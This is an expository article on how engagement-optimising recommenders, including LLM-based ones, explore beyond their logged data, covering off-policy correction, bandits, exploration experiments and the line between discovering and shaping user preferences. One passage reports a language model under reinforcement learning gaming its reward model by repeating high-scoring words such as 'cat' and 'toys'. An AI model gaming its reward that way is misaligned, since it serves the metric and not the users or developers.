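# How engagement-optimising systems discover user preferences beyond their training data

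## What engagement-optimising systems learn from, and what exploration adds

An engagement-optimising system is a program that chooses what to show or say to a person and is trained by its developers to increase engagement. Engagement is measured use of a product, such as clicks, watch time, conversation length or return visits. The best-known examples are the recommendation feeds of TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and X (formerly Twitter), and some commercial chatbots are now examples too. These systems learn from records of people's past behaviour. The records are never complete, because a person can have a taste that their clicks haven't revealed, or can develop one after a few weeks of watching. It is therefore an open question how far such a system can discover what holds someone's attention beyond what its data already show, and at what point it is creating a preference rather than finding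 one.

### How a feed turns clicks into choices

Training starts with a log of what the system showed users and how they reacted. TikTok (2023) says its signals include the videos a person likes or shares, the accounts they follow and the comments they post, along with captions, sounds and hashtags. Engineers fit a model to the log to predict how likely a given person is to have each reaction to a given item.

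X offers the clearest view of the next step, because the company has published much of its code. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, reconstruct the version of March 2023. When a user opens the timeline, the software gathers about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user follows. A simple statistical model thins the pool. A neural network then takes in several thousand facts about the user, the author and the post, and outputs a probability for each kind of reaction. Filters remove posts that are too old, that the user has already seen or that carry a safety flag, as *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) describes for the 2025 code. What remains gets a score:

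S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Each p is the predicted probability of one reaction, such as a like or a reply, and each w is the weight that X gives that reaction. The post with the highest score goes to the top.

In machine learning, a policy is the rule that turns knowledge of a user into a choice, and the reward is the number the system is trained to maximise. In a feed like X's, the network only forecasts the user's reactions, and a separate step sorts posts by score. Li and Gao make the same division, treating the probabilities as forecasts and the weights as the platform's judgement of what a reaction is worth.

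That judgement can change quickly. In the 2023 code, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. The weights that X published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5, and *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026), relaying Business Insider's reading of them, put a copied link at about 20. For example, a post that starts arguments might have a 2% chance of a reply and a 10% chance of a like, while a joke might have a 0.2% chance of a reply and a 30% chance of a like. Counting only replies and likes, and with users' tastes unchanged, the argumentative post scores well above the joke under the 2023 weights (0.32 against 0.18) but slightly below it under those of August 2026 (0.15 against 0.16).

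The method works by the platforms' own measures. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, reports that Facebook and Instagram moved some users to semi-chronological feeds in 2020. Over the following three months, those users' time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. The ordinary ranking also used many terms besides predicted engagement, so predicted engagement does not account for all of the drop.

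A click may not measure a preference. In an example from the same paper, someone who likes a photo of a celebrity at the Grammys may care about the awards, the artist or the dress. Signals can also move in different directions. After YouTube switched in 2012 from maximising clicks to maximising a mixture of clicks and watch time, clicks fell at first, but over the longer run more people kept coming back.

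A chatbot can learn in much the same way from different material. Its log records conversations and how users reacted: whether they replied, how long they stayed and whether they returned the next day. Developers can use that log to train a reward model, a second model that stands in for real users by predicting the reward a response would earn. The chatbot writes several candidate replies and the reward model scores them. The developers then either send the best-scoring reply or adjust the chatbot to write similar replies more often. The policy is the language model itself, and it has far more options than any feed because it composes each reply instead of picking from existing posts.

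### The feedback loop

Developers retrain these systems on fresh logs of users' reactions to what the previous version chose, so each version's choices produce the next version's training data. This cycle is called the feedback loop. Users can react only to what they see, so the logs contain no reactions to items the system did not show. The literature review *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that this gap affects test data as well as training data. A team that checks a new model against its own logs can confirm that the model is accurate on the items the old one favoured, but will learn very little about its accuracy on other items.

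In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated the feedback loop between users and recommenders. They started with real purchase records from Amazon and listening records from the music service Last.fm. Simulated users then took a fixed share of their choices from a recommender, which the researchers retrained every month for two simulated years. Each user's consumption grew steadily less varied with all eight recommenders and on both datasets.

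Some of that narrowing probably comes from how the users were simulated. It followed a similar course whatever share of recommendations they accepted, and the rule for their independent choices drew 40% of its candidates from their own past consumption and another 40% from popular items. The recommender's effect is easier to see in the Amazon population's total purchases. With one of the algorithms, raising the share of accepted recommendations from 20% to 80% increased purchases of coffee, the most popular item, by 36% and cut purchases of electrical outlets by 86%.

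### Support, distribution shift and exploration

The support of a policy is the set of options to which it gives more than zero probability, and the support of a dataset is the set of options that occur in it. More data improve the estimates for options inside the dataset's support, but the system can only guess about other options by extrapolating from ones that look similar. A post that is not among X's 1,500 candidates has no chance of appearing on that occasion, however high its score would have been. Support is harder to apply to a language model, which gives almost any sentence some tiny probability. But a reply that the model would write once in a trillion attempts will not turn up in training, so the support that matters in practice is much smaller than the formal one.

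Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which a system trained and the data it meets in use. A football tournament ends or an app launches in a new country, and predictions fitted to last month's clicks go wrong. A new policy can have the same effect if it starts to show items that the old one avoided, since it then relies on the model's estimates exactly where the log is thinnest. (A learner can also cause a shift by changing its users, a possibility that researchers have tested directly.)

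The usual remedy for a log that contains too little data is exploration, which means choosing an option partly to learn how users respond to it. Its opposite, exploitation, means choosing whatever looks best according to current estimates.

Suppose a feed can show one user three kinds of video. The user clicks on sport 30% of the time and on music 25%. They would click on woodworking 60% of the time, but the feed has never shown it and estimates 10%. A policy that always picks the highest estimate shows sport every time and gets about 300 clicks per 1,000 recommendations. Its support for this user is a single option. After a million recommendations, its estimate for sport will be very accurate, but its estimate for woodworking will still be 10%.

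Suppose the policy now picks at random among the three kinds 5% of the time. A third of those picks, or about 17 in every 1,000 recommendations, are woodworking, and they get about 10 clicks. How quickly the estimate recovers depends on how much weight the system gives its existing 10% estimate. If that estimate counts as ten earlier showings with one click, the 17 new showings bring the tally to 11 clicks in 27, or 41%, which already puts woodworking ahead of sport. If it counts as a hundred earlier showings, woodworking needs about 67 new showings to catch up, which takes some 4,000 recommendations. Once woodworking leads, the feed gets about 589 clicks per 1,000 recommendations, nearly double what it got before.

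If the 10% had been right, the random picks would have lost about four clicks per 1,000. Real platforms also lose engagement this way. *PIE* (2023), a study of exploration in a large video recommender, compared several test groups to separate the engagement lost by showing uncertain videos from the benefit of learning from them. Showing the videos without learning from them lowered engagement by 0.53%. Any benefit comes later, and *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) attributes it to a larger pool of content that the system can recommend.

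Random choice works less well when there are more than a few options. If the system picked at random from a million videos for the same 5% of recommendations, it would show this user any particular video about once in 20 million recommendations. Industrial recommenders therefore use what they already know to choose which videos to try.

### Three meanings of "beyond the training data"

The example left open where the 10% came from, and the answer decides what sort of discovery woodworking would be.

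The preference may be one that this user has not shown but similar users have. Recommenders often rely on collaborative filtering, which assumes that people's preferences resemble those of others with similar behaviour or background (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022, *Recognising the importance of preference change*). Perhaps the log contains a few hundred sport fans who linger on tool reviews and love woodworking, but the model has grouped this user with sport fans in general. A better model could then raise its estimate of the user's interest in woodworking without testing it on them. This is the least demanding of the three meanings, because the system's data already covers the taste even though this user's record does not.

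Or the system may never have tried woodworking on anyone, in which case 10% is just its default guess for new material. This happens constantly. *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes platforms that receive millions of new items a day with no engagement data, and whose models tend to favour what is already popular. A video's content gives some help, since a film about chisels resembles other films about carpentry, but eventually the system has to show the video to someone. For a chatbot, the untried option might be a way of replying that no earlier version used.

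In the most demanding sense, a preference beyond the training data is one that did not exist until the system produced it, so neither the logs nor a trial on the first day could have revealed it. Each case in the following sections fits at least one of these three meanings, and some fit two.

### Discovery and shaping

In preference discovery, the system learns of a taste the user already had, while in preference shaping it changes what the user wants, whether or not anyone intended it to. The two can look alike, as a small change to the example shows.

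Suppose a second user feels the same about sport and music but at first clicks on woodworking only 10% of the time, as the system estimates. Each showing raises that rate by one percentage point, up to 60%. After 50 showings, both users click on woodworking 60% of the time, and an analyst who looks only at recent clicks cannot tell them apart.

The exploring policy from before would bring this second user to that point without any plan to do so. It shows woodworking 17 times per 1,000 recommendations, so the fiftieth showing comes after about 3,000. Those 50 showings yield about 17 clicks. With the starting weight of one click in ten included, the tally is about 18 in 60, or 30%, level with sport. Soon afterwards woodworking becomes the feed's main choice, and by now the user really does like it. The policy has shaped the user's taste even though it is myopic, meaning that it optimises only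 the immediate response.

Early clicks are one of two kinds of evidence that could separate the users. In the first ten showings, the user with the existing taste clicks about six times, and the user whose taste is growing clicks once or twice. This comparison works only if the early records survive and nothing else affected the clicks. If a friend had just set up a workshop, for example, the user's clicks would rise in the same way.

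An unexposed comparison group controls for the friend's influence. The platform picks some similar users at random, shows them no woodworking for the whole period, and then offers it once to everybody. If the taste was there all along, both groups click about 60% of the time. If the showings produced it, the unexposed group stays near 10%. Platforms can already run this kind of test. Cunningham and colleagues describe holdout groups that go without new features for six to twelve months, but also launch tests that last only a week or two, too short to detect a taste that builds over months. Platforms usually measure clicks, impressions and active users in both, so they would have to decide to measure taste as well.

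Without such a comparison, it is hard to tell why a recommender keeps improving. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, list the possible explanations: it may have learned about its users, the users may have changed, or it may have taught them to behave in ways that raise its score. *Influencing Bandits* (2024), a mathematical treatment of recommenders that steer a population, notes that exploration can expose people to things they come to prefer, and that exploitation can also shape preferences by strengthening weak ones, as the policy that showed only sport might have done.

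Users may welcome having their preferences shaped. Ashton and Franklin mention that one of them dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them. They call preferences about one's own preferences meta-preferences, and argue that only these can separate a change the user welcomes from manipulation. Clicks are a poor guide to meta-preferences, because someone who is glad to have come to enjoy woodworking can leave the same log as someone who regrets it.

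## YouTube recommenders that try what the logs leave out

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes an attempt by Google's engineers to get a YouTube recommender past the limits of its own log. They trained it by reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program learns a policy that earns as much reward as possible over a series of choices. The system was one of several recommenders that picked candidates from a catalogue of millions of videos, and a separate model ranked the candidates before users saw them. For each user, a neural network turned the viewing history into a list of numbers and used it to give every video a probability of being picked. The reward reflected the user's activity over the next four to ten hours, and a video that the user did not click earned nothing.

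### Correcting for what the old policy showed

The training method, REINFORCE, dates from 1992 and is the simplest policy-gradient algorithm. After each choice it changes the network's parameters in proportion to

R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy recommends video a to a user in state s, R is the reward that followed, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change that makes the video more likely. A video followed by a high reward therefore becomes more likely to be recommended, which makes the others less likely.

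The formula is correct only if the policy in training made the choices itself. YouTube could not deploy a new policy after every small update, so the engineers trained it on choices that earlier versions and other recommenders had made. A video that the old systems showed a thousand times therefore produces a hundred times as many updates as one they showed ten times, even if the second video earned more per showing.

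Chen, Beutel and colleagues demonstrate the problem with ten items. Item 1 gives a reward of 1, item 2 gives 2, and so on, so the best policy always picks item 10. The old policy that generated the log shows the worst items most often. It shows item i with probability (11 − i)/55, which is 10/55 for item 1 and only 1/55 for item 10.

Without a correction, the learner ends up choosing each item in proportion to its reward times its frequency in the log. That product is proportional to i(11 − i), which adds up to 220 across the ten items. Items 5 and 6 are each chosen with probability 30/220, or about 13.6%. Item 10 is chosen with probability 10/220, or about 4.5%, the same as item 1. The average reward rises from 4 under the old policy to 5.5, the same as picking at random would give.

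The remedy is to multiply each update by a weight:

w = π(a | s) / β(a | s)

β is the probability that the old policy gave to the same choice. Suppose the new policy currently gives every item 10%. One logged showing of item 10 then counts 5.5 times, and one showing of item 1 counts 0.55 times. The weights cancel out the imbalance in the log, and the learner ends up always picking item 10. This is called off-policy correction, because it lets one policy learn from data that another policy collected.

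YouTube's correction was only approximate. The engineers had no record of β because the log came from several recommenders, so they trained a second output of the network to estimate it. They also capped the weights at about 20, because a very large weight lets a single lucky click dominate training. When they raised the cap to about 148, watch time fell by 0.52%. They corrected only for the current choice, ignoring the later choices that also contributed to the reward.

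Even so, the correction nearly tripled the share of nominations that came from outside the previously most-nominated videos. Users viewed 0.53% more videos, though total watch time did not change significantly.

A second correction accounted for YouTube showing a whole page of videos. If the system makes K draws from its policy, and a video has probability π of being picked on each draw, the video appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − π)^K. With the 16 draws that YouTube assumed, a video needs a π of only about 4% for an even chance of appearing. The engineers rewrote the update to raise this chance of appearing, so training stops raising a video's π once the video is likely to appear, which leaves room for others. Watch time rose by 0.85%, and the number of videos viewed fell by 0.16%.

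### What no weighting can recover

Suppose the old policy had never shown item 10. Weights apply only to showings in the log, so they could not correct for its absence. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove more generally that the weighted estimate of a policy's value omits exactly the reward the policy would earn from options the log could not contain, however large the log grows. A policy that always picked item 10 would have a true value of 10 but an estimated value of 0, so the learner would settle on item 9.

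Retraining does not solve this. In the original example, an uncorrected learner that collected its own next log would multiply each item's share by its reward every round. Item 10 would rise from 4.5% to 8.3% in the following round, and further after that, but an item that started at zero would stay there.

The missing value can also mislead in the opposite direction. The learner treats an untried option as worth 0, which is the worst possible score if rewards run from 0 upwards but the best if engineers score outcomes from −1 to 0. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example on the second scale where the learner may choose a policy worth −0.7 over one worth −0.1, even with unlimited data. Such a learner could favour or avoid untried options purely because of where its engineers set zero.

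The same paper compares three ways to limit the damage. Engineers can bar the policy from unsupported options, restrict training to policies that rarely choose them, or use a model to predict the missing rewards from similar options. Restricting the policies worked particularly well in the paper's tests. Only the third method lets a policy favour something new, but the predicted rewards may be wrong.

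The alternative is to collect the missing data. In *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021) propose an algorithm that learns from the log about the options it covers and uses live trials only for the rest. This keeps the number of trials, and so the burden on users, as low as possible.

YouTube's engineers also ran live trials in which the system looked up a large set of the videos it rated most probable, always kept the top few, and filled the remaining places by sampling from the rest of the set. They ruled out picking videos at random because some of the results would have been inappropriate. Sampling from the set gives many more videos a chance to enter the log, but a video rated too low for the set can enter only if another recommender nominates it.

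In a first live test, sampling recommendations made no significant difference to watch time. A second test measured the value of the data that sampling produced. For 95% of users, one model always chose the most probable videos, and it trained only on those users' logs. Another model sampled recommendations for the remaining 5%, and its training data included their logs. Both models trained on the same amount of data. Watch time was 0.07% higher with the model that sampled, which is a small gain, but only 5% of users had received sampled recommendations.

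### Paying extra for new interests

Three years later, in *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, another Google team (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) built exploration into training. They started from the same REINFORCE design and tested two main changes on a platform with billions of users. The first added a bonus for spreading probability over many videos. The second multiplied the reward by four whenever a user enjoyed a video on a topic they had not engaged with in the past week. The team defined topics by sorting videos into 10,000 clusters, based on which ones people tended to watch in succession.

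On recorded data, both changes raised the average dissimilarity in topic between recommended videos from 0.78 to 0.86. The team's score for how often recommendations were both new to the user and welcome fell from 0.037 to 0.033 with the bonus but rose to 0.044 with the multiplier. Both changes made the recommendations less accurate overall.

The live results followed the same pattern. The bonus did not significantly improve the platform's main measure of user enjoyment, while the multiplier improved it over a six-week test. Users who got the multiplier also engaged with more topics each week than the control group, and the gap widened over time. When the team marked which videos in each user's history had been welcome surprises, more of the casual users (those active on one to four days a fortnight) became regular users. Variety alone did little for users in these tests, and a version of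 the multiplier that rewarded new creators rather than new topics also did not change the main measure.

The widening gap could reflect either preference discovery or preference shaping, because the test did not end by offering both groups the same topics.

A topic could also count as "new" if the user had engaged with it before, but not recently. When the system checked only the past week of a user's history, 19% of the training examples qualified for the multiplier, compared with 12% when it checked the past year. More than a third of the examples rewarded under the one-week check were therefore on topics the user had engaged with within the past year.

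### Why ordinary tests miss the benefit

Exploration has been hard to justify inside companies because standard experiments tend to show no gain or even a loss. In an A/B test, engineers give one random group of users the new system, leave another group on the old one, and compare the two. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* explains how this hides the benefit. Users in the exploring group watch more videos that may not suit them, but if one of those videos turns out to be good, the old system can recommend it to the control group too. Both systems also usually train on the same pooled log, so both learn from the exploring group's responses.

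The team therefore split the videos as well as the users. Each arm of the experiment paired 5% of users with 5% of the videos, and users could see only the videos in their own arm. The proportions matter because 5% of users exploring the entire catalogue would hardly change it. One arm reserved places for new and little-watched videos, and the other ran the normal system. The researchers then counted the videos that became successful after their reserved showings ended, so the extra exposure could not directly inflate the count.

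In the exploring arm, 119% more videos passed 100 positive interactions within a week, and 59% more passed 1,000. Over three months, about 50% more videos passed each of the thresholds from 10,000 to 10 million. Part of the growth came from creators, who produced more successful videos there, so the figures reflect a change in supply as well as the discovery of what viewers already liked.

The researchers ran a separate four-week test of whether users benefit from a larger pool of videos. They hid a random share of the videos from each user in the test group, and the number of people who had a satisfying visit each day fell, with larger drops when they hid more videos. They infer that adding videos would help, but removing videos at random is only indirect evidence for that, and they note that the benefit may level off.

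Another experiment tested whether the data gathered by exploring improves a model. One model was trained only on the exploring group's log and another only on the control group's. Each then recommended videos to users through the same system, which did no exploring. Users served by the first model were more satisfied, and the difference grew over three months. Since neither set of users was seeing exploratory videos, the gain must have come from what the model had learned.

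### Exploring where the model is uncertain

Reserving places for new videos takes no account of how much the model already knows about each one. The same team therefore built a neural linear bandit, which explores more where predictions are less certain. (A bandit is a learner that repeatedly picks one of several options and sees the reward only for the one it picked.) It keeps the platform's existing ranking network and uses the network's last layer, which describes each pairing of a user and a video with 128 numbers. Call this list φ. A linear model turns φ into a prediction of whether the user will finish the video, and the usual statistics of linear regression give the uncertainty of that prediction:

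variance = σ² φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ

Σ is a running total that the system builds from the φ of every training example, and σ² is a constant for noise. The more similar pairings the log contains, the smaller the variance. The system then uses a method called Thompson sampling, in which it draws each video's score at random from a bell curve with this variance, centred on the prediction, and ranks the videos by those scores.

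Suppose one video has a predicted score of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and another has 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The second video gets the higher draw about 31% of the time. If further showings confirm the 0.25 and reduce the standard deviation to 0.02, this chance falls to about 1%, so exploration decreases without anyone having to turn it off.

In a six-week live test, the number of satisfied daily users rose, and people responded positively to 1.25% more topics. When the team again split both users and videos, about 5% more videos passed 100 interactions within a week, and about 5% more passed 1,000. Reserving places had produced a far larger increase.

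The bandit's uncertainty was higher for newer and less popular videos, but was almost unrelated to how active the user was (a correlation of 0.02). So it mainly tested unfamiliar videos and did not single out users the platform had little data on. It could test only the hundreds of videos that earlier stages had nominated.

### Separating the value to users from the value of the data

*PIE*, an experiment by engineers at Meta on the video service Facebook Watch, searched for new interests for each user. It looked for creators rather than single videos because there are far fewer of them. Starting from the creators a user already watched, the software followed links of shared engagement to other creators, then removed those that were low quality or already known to the user. For each remaining creator, it counted how many exploratory videos the user had watched or ignored, and used Thompson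 sampling to decide which creator to try next. A final step kept exploratory videos at about 6% of what the user saw.

The engineers independently varied whether users saw exploratory videos and whether the model had trained on data from exploration, which produced four groups. Both models had training sets of the same size. The table compares three of the groups with the one that had neither exploratory videos nor exploration data. A strong connection means that a user engaged with the same creator at least a set number of times within a set period. Meta did not publish the number or the length of the period.

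| Users saw exploratory videos | Model trained on exploration data | Strong connections to creators | Strong connections to new creators | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | +0.55% | +0.11% | −0.53% |
| No | Yes | No significant change | No significant change | +0.28% |
| Yes | Yes | +3.50% | +0.85% | No significant change |

The first row shows the direct effect of exploration on users who saw exploratory videos, and the second shows how useful the resulting data was for users who saw none. The third row is the most informative, because strong connections rose by 3.50% when users both saw exploratory videos and had a model that learned from them. That is over six times the gain from the videos alone, probably because the model could follow up on each user's own reactions. In the second row, the model had learned only from other people's reactions, which did not help it connect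 users with creators. If so, data from other users improved recommendations in general, but finding a person's undiscovered tastes required showing exploratory videos to that person.

The four-week test found no significant effect on how much video people watched or how often they returned. Its main improvement was therefore in a measure that Meta chose because it had correlated with later engagement.

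### What work from 2026 has changed

YouTube's engineers corrected only for the current choice. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) multiplied the weights for up to ten successive choices when training a music recommender on a public dataset of five billion interactions. They estimated the reward per session from logged data, with no live test, at 0.613 without correction, 0.625 with one weight and 0.631 with ten. The method still requires the old policy to have given some probability to everything the new one might play.

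The team got its best balance of results by capping the weights at 0.5, far below YouTube's cap of about 20. A cap this low lets the correction reduce the influence of choices that the new policy would rarely make, but the correction can hardly boost a track that the old policy neglected. In the ten-item example, a learner that starts with equal probabilities has no weight below 0.55, so a cap of 0.5 would initially make all the weights equal and remove the correction.

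Chapagain (2026) points out in *CASP* that the candidate generator in a two-stage recommender decides which items can enter the log, so replacing it also changes which policies engineers can evaluate. Chapagain proposes subtracting a penalty from a policy's estimated value when the policy relies on rarely logged items. This makes the choice of policy safer and more conservative. In the ten-item example, always picking item 10 has a penalty score of 55, and always picking item 8 has about 18. If each point subtracts 0.2 from the estimated value, always picking item 8 ranks higher, even though item 10 has a higher reward.

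In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) ask how a company should choose what to show in order to get a useful log. Showing mostly high-reward options makes the estimates steadier, but risks leaving out options that a future policy would use.

Newer recommenders that generate suggestions much as a language model generates text can also train on candidates that no earlier system showed. *TAGR* (2026), a system for advertising in live streams, alternates between short bursts of training on fresh candidates from its current policy and training on logged feedback, which keeps it close to what users have actually done. Users haven't reacted to the fresh candidates, so the reward has to come from another source. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (2026) uses an external evaluator, and acknowledges that nothing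 guarantees a match with what users value beyond what that reward captures. If the evaluator was itself trained on the old logs, as reward models usually are, it lacks the same data that the policy lacked.

### Learned or designed?

Engineers designed the exploration in all of the live systems. They decided that YouTube's recommender would sample, that a new topic would earn four times the reward and that 6% of a Facebook Watch feed would be exploratory. The systems learned which trials had succeeded. The neural linear bandit had the most control over its exploration, since its uncertainty determined which videos to try, but engineers had written the sampling rule and set the noise constant. Ordinary training for engagement worked against exploration. Meta's engineers added their blending step because a well-optimised ranker usually pushes uncertain videos down the feed.

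The YouTube system might have learned to explore by itself, because its reward covered several hours and the network updated its description of the user after each video. A nomination that revealed a new taste could therefore have earned credit for the better recommendations that followed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) notes that the YouTube paper never tested whether the longer reward period contributed anything, and that its simulations could not have shown this because they had no changing user state.

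Both designs also limited how far the search could go. YouTube sampled only from videos that the model already rated highly, and Meta started its search from creators that the user already watched. Neither method would easily find an interest unrelated to a person's past engagement, which is one reason engineers have started to ask language models for candidates.

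## Language models that suggest interests a user has never shown

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs for User Interest Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, explain why Google turned to language models for exploration. The company already ran models to find new interests, including bandits, but these learned from logged cases of users moving from one topic to another, so they stayed inside the feedback loop. A language model learns from a vast body of general text, so it may connect two topics that no recommender has ever shown to the same person.

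A general-purpose language model has little information about a platform's newest videos or how its users behave, and it is too slow for a feed that has to respond in about a tenth of a second. The team therefore used the model only to select topics to try, and a conventional recommender selected the videos.

### From two recent interests to a third

The first step sorts videos into interest clusters, groups of videos on one topic. Software describes each video with 256 numbers based on its title, hashtags, images and sound. It then links similar videos and divides the resulting network into clusters with roughly equal traffic. The team used 761 clusters, each with a list of keywords that a language model can read.

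The engineers then give the language model the keywords of two clusters that a user has watched and ask it for a new and different cluster that the user will watch next. There are 761 × 761 = 579,121 possible pairs, few enough to run the model on all of them in a few hours and store the answers in a table. When someone opens the app, the system samples two videos they watched in the past 30 days and looks up the suggestion for that pair of clusters. A conventional recommender then picks videos for that person from the suggested cluster only.

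This last restriction matters for a user like the sport fan whose feed underestimated their taste for woodworking. If the table suggests woodworking, the recommender compares woodworking videos only with each other, so the low estimate cannot exclude them at this stage.

The table gives the same suggestion to any two people whose sampled videos fall in the same pair of clusters, whatever else they watch. The suggested cluster is new relative to that pair, but it may already be one of the user's favourites. In live tests on a short-video platform with billions of users, the team therefore counted an impression as novel only if the user had never interacted with its cluster. By that measure, the system recommended more novel videos than any production model in the comparison. Its rate of positive feedback was much higher than that of the existing exploration models and similar to that of models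 that only exploit known tastes. Total watch time rose, and more people watched videos from many different clusters in a week.

### How the logs come back in

The language model first had to learn to answer with one of the 761 keyword lists, so the engineers fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on a small set of examples. They started with about 250,000 logged cases in which a user had watched videos from two clusters and then taken up a new one. In the paper's example, the first two clusters are buses and tropical fruit, and the new one is sea life, with sharks, dolphins and mermaids. For each of the 761 clusters, the engineers kept the ten pairs that most often came before it, which gave 7,610 examples.

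All of these cases come from the old system's log. A user who took up sea life had either searched for it or been shown it by a recommender, so fine-tuning teaches the language model to imitate introductions the platform already makes, starting with the most common.

The small number of examples limits this effect, because they cover at most 1.3% of the pairs in the table and the model has to generalise to the rest. Giving every cluster ten examples also helped, because a model fine-tuned on a random selection kept suggesting the same few clusters. The fine-tuned model matched logged transitions far less often on new cases than on its training examples, which the team takes as a sign that it still relied mainly on general knowledge. A model that guessed poorly would show the same gap, so the live tests are better evidence that the suggestions were good.

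A model fine-tuned once also goes out of date. In *Balancing Fine-tuning and RAG*, Meng, Ling and colleagues (2025) took the five clusters that most often followed a given pair and compared each month's list with the next. The average overlap was 0.17, on a scale where identical lists score 1, lists sharing one cluster score 0.11 and lists sharing two score 0.25. Most of a typical list therefore changed within a month. In response, Google fine-tuned the model every month and rebuilt the table several times a week, using prompts that included the cluster that had most often come next in recent data. The fresh prompts raised the platform's measure of satisfied users by 0.11% (95% confidence interval 0.00% to 0.21%). They also added more logged behaviour to the model's input, so keeping up with what users currently do conflicts with suggesting interests beyond it.

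### Ranking suggestions by how users react

In *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that some of their language model's suggestions had no sensible connection to the user's interests. Adding more logged examples did not make the suggestions more novel, and the model already had a 40% chance of repeating its training data. They then tried reinforcement learning, with a reward model trained on users' preferences. After 5,000 steps, the share of suggestions in the correct format had fallen from over 99% to 2%, and the model kept proposing words that earned high rewards, such as "cat", "BTS" and "toys".

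The team then gave the two jobs to separate language models. One proposes about five times as many new clusters as the system needs, using a setting that makes its output more varied. The other, a reward model, predicts how well users with a given pair of interests will receive each proposal, and the system keeps the highest-scoring ones. Both steps run before the table goes live, so they add no delay for users.

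The reward model learned from users' reactions to the first model's suggestions, such as clicks, likes and viewing time. Unlike the log used for fine-tuning, this data includes suggestions that the older recommenders might never have made. Each round can broaden the range of suggestions covered by the next round's data. But the scores are averages over everyone with the same pair of interests, so they may not reflect one user's unusual taste.

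In live tests, ranking the proposals made them slightly less novel, but they were still more novel than those of any other model in the comparison. People played and finished more of the recommended videos and engaged with more clusters. The number of clusters they engaged with rose more among active users, possibly because those users had supplied more of the feedback.

### Starting from the video itself

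Another Google team gave the language model images as well as text. In *Serendipitous Recommendation with Multimodal LLM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) started from a single video the user had watched. The model received four frames from the video, described what they showed, and named a cluster to try next. A conventional recommender again chose the videos.

The team wanted suggestions that were surprising but still relevant, so they used training examples in which the next video came from a different cluster but the same broader topic. A jump from buses to sea life would probably not have qualified. The system also processed only the most popular videos, which made up 80% of impressions, so it had no suggestions after an obscure one.

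In a live test of more than 30 days, more people spent over ten minutes a day on the platform, and users engaged with more distinct videos. The model also had the highest novelty score of those compared, but a video counted as novel if no other model in the system had recommended it. The score therefore shows that the model widened the pool of candidate videos, but not that it found interests new to the user.

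### Personas in plain language

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*, dropped both the table and the fixed list of clusters. Their language model reads video titles from a long stretch of a person's watch history and writes a persona, a description of the person's interests in ordinary words. It summarises each existing interest in a short label and adds three exploratory interests that are related to it but new. The system writes the persona in the background and uses it on the person's next visit.

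To keep costs down, the team trained a small model, Gemini Nano, to imitate the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. An automated judge rated Nano's exploratory ideas slightly less creative than Pro's. It rated a mid-sized model's ideas slightly more creative than Pro's, but that model was too slow and expensive to deploy.

For each request, the system picked one summarised and one exploratory interest at random and looked for videos related to each. Over more than 30 days, watch time rose by 0.04%, the number of active users by 0.03% and the number of topics people engaged with by 0.04%. Casual users accounted for most of the gain in satisfied watch time. The number of users with several lasting topics rose by 0.03%, and the team concludes that personas turn chance discoveries into lasting interests. Turning discoveries into lasting interests could involve shaping preferences as well as discovering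 them. The experimental group received videos related to both kinds of interest, so these totals do not show how much the exploratory ones contributed.

### The ranker as a bottleneck

Videos from exploratory interests received 40.91% fewer impressions than those from summarised interests, but were 13.6% more likely to be watched once shown. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) suggest that the ranking models are poor at surfacing new content. This is plausible, since a ranker trained on past engagement has little data about a topic the user has never watched.

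The two percentages don't prove that the ranker is too strict, because a perfectly accurate ranker could produce them. If it shows every video with at least a 20% chance of being watched, and all 100 candidates from familiar interests have a 30% chance, it shows all 100. If 59 of 100 exploratory candidates have a 34% chance and the rest have 5%, it shows only those 59. The exploratory videos then get 41% fewer impressions and are 13% more likely to be watched when shown. Showing people a random sample of the videos that the ranker rejects would reveal whether it is too strict.

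Alibaba's engineers found a bias in the opposite direction on the shopping app Taobao. Fan, Meng and colleagues (2026) report in *From Waste to Discovery* that the ranker predicted 14.7% more clicks than it got on videos from categories the user had not seen recently, compared with 4.2% more for familiar categories. Adding random videos from unfamiliar categories to the candidates produced no significant gain in discovery. The team then saved videos that the ranker had scored highly but that were not shown for lack of space, and resubmitted those from unfamiliar categories as candidates over the following month. Users discovered 3.47% more categories, so at least some good candidates had been left out for lack of space. Because this method relies on the ranker's own scores, it cannot recover videos that the ranker wrongly scores low. It also did almost nothing for the least active users,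 who generate few spare candidates.

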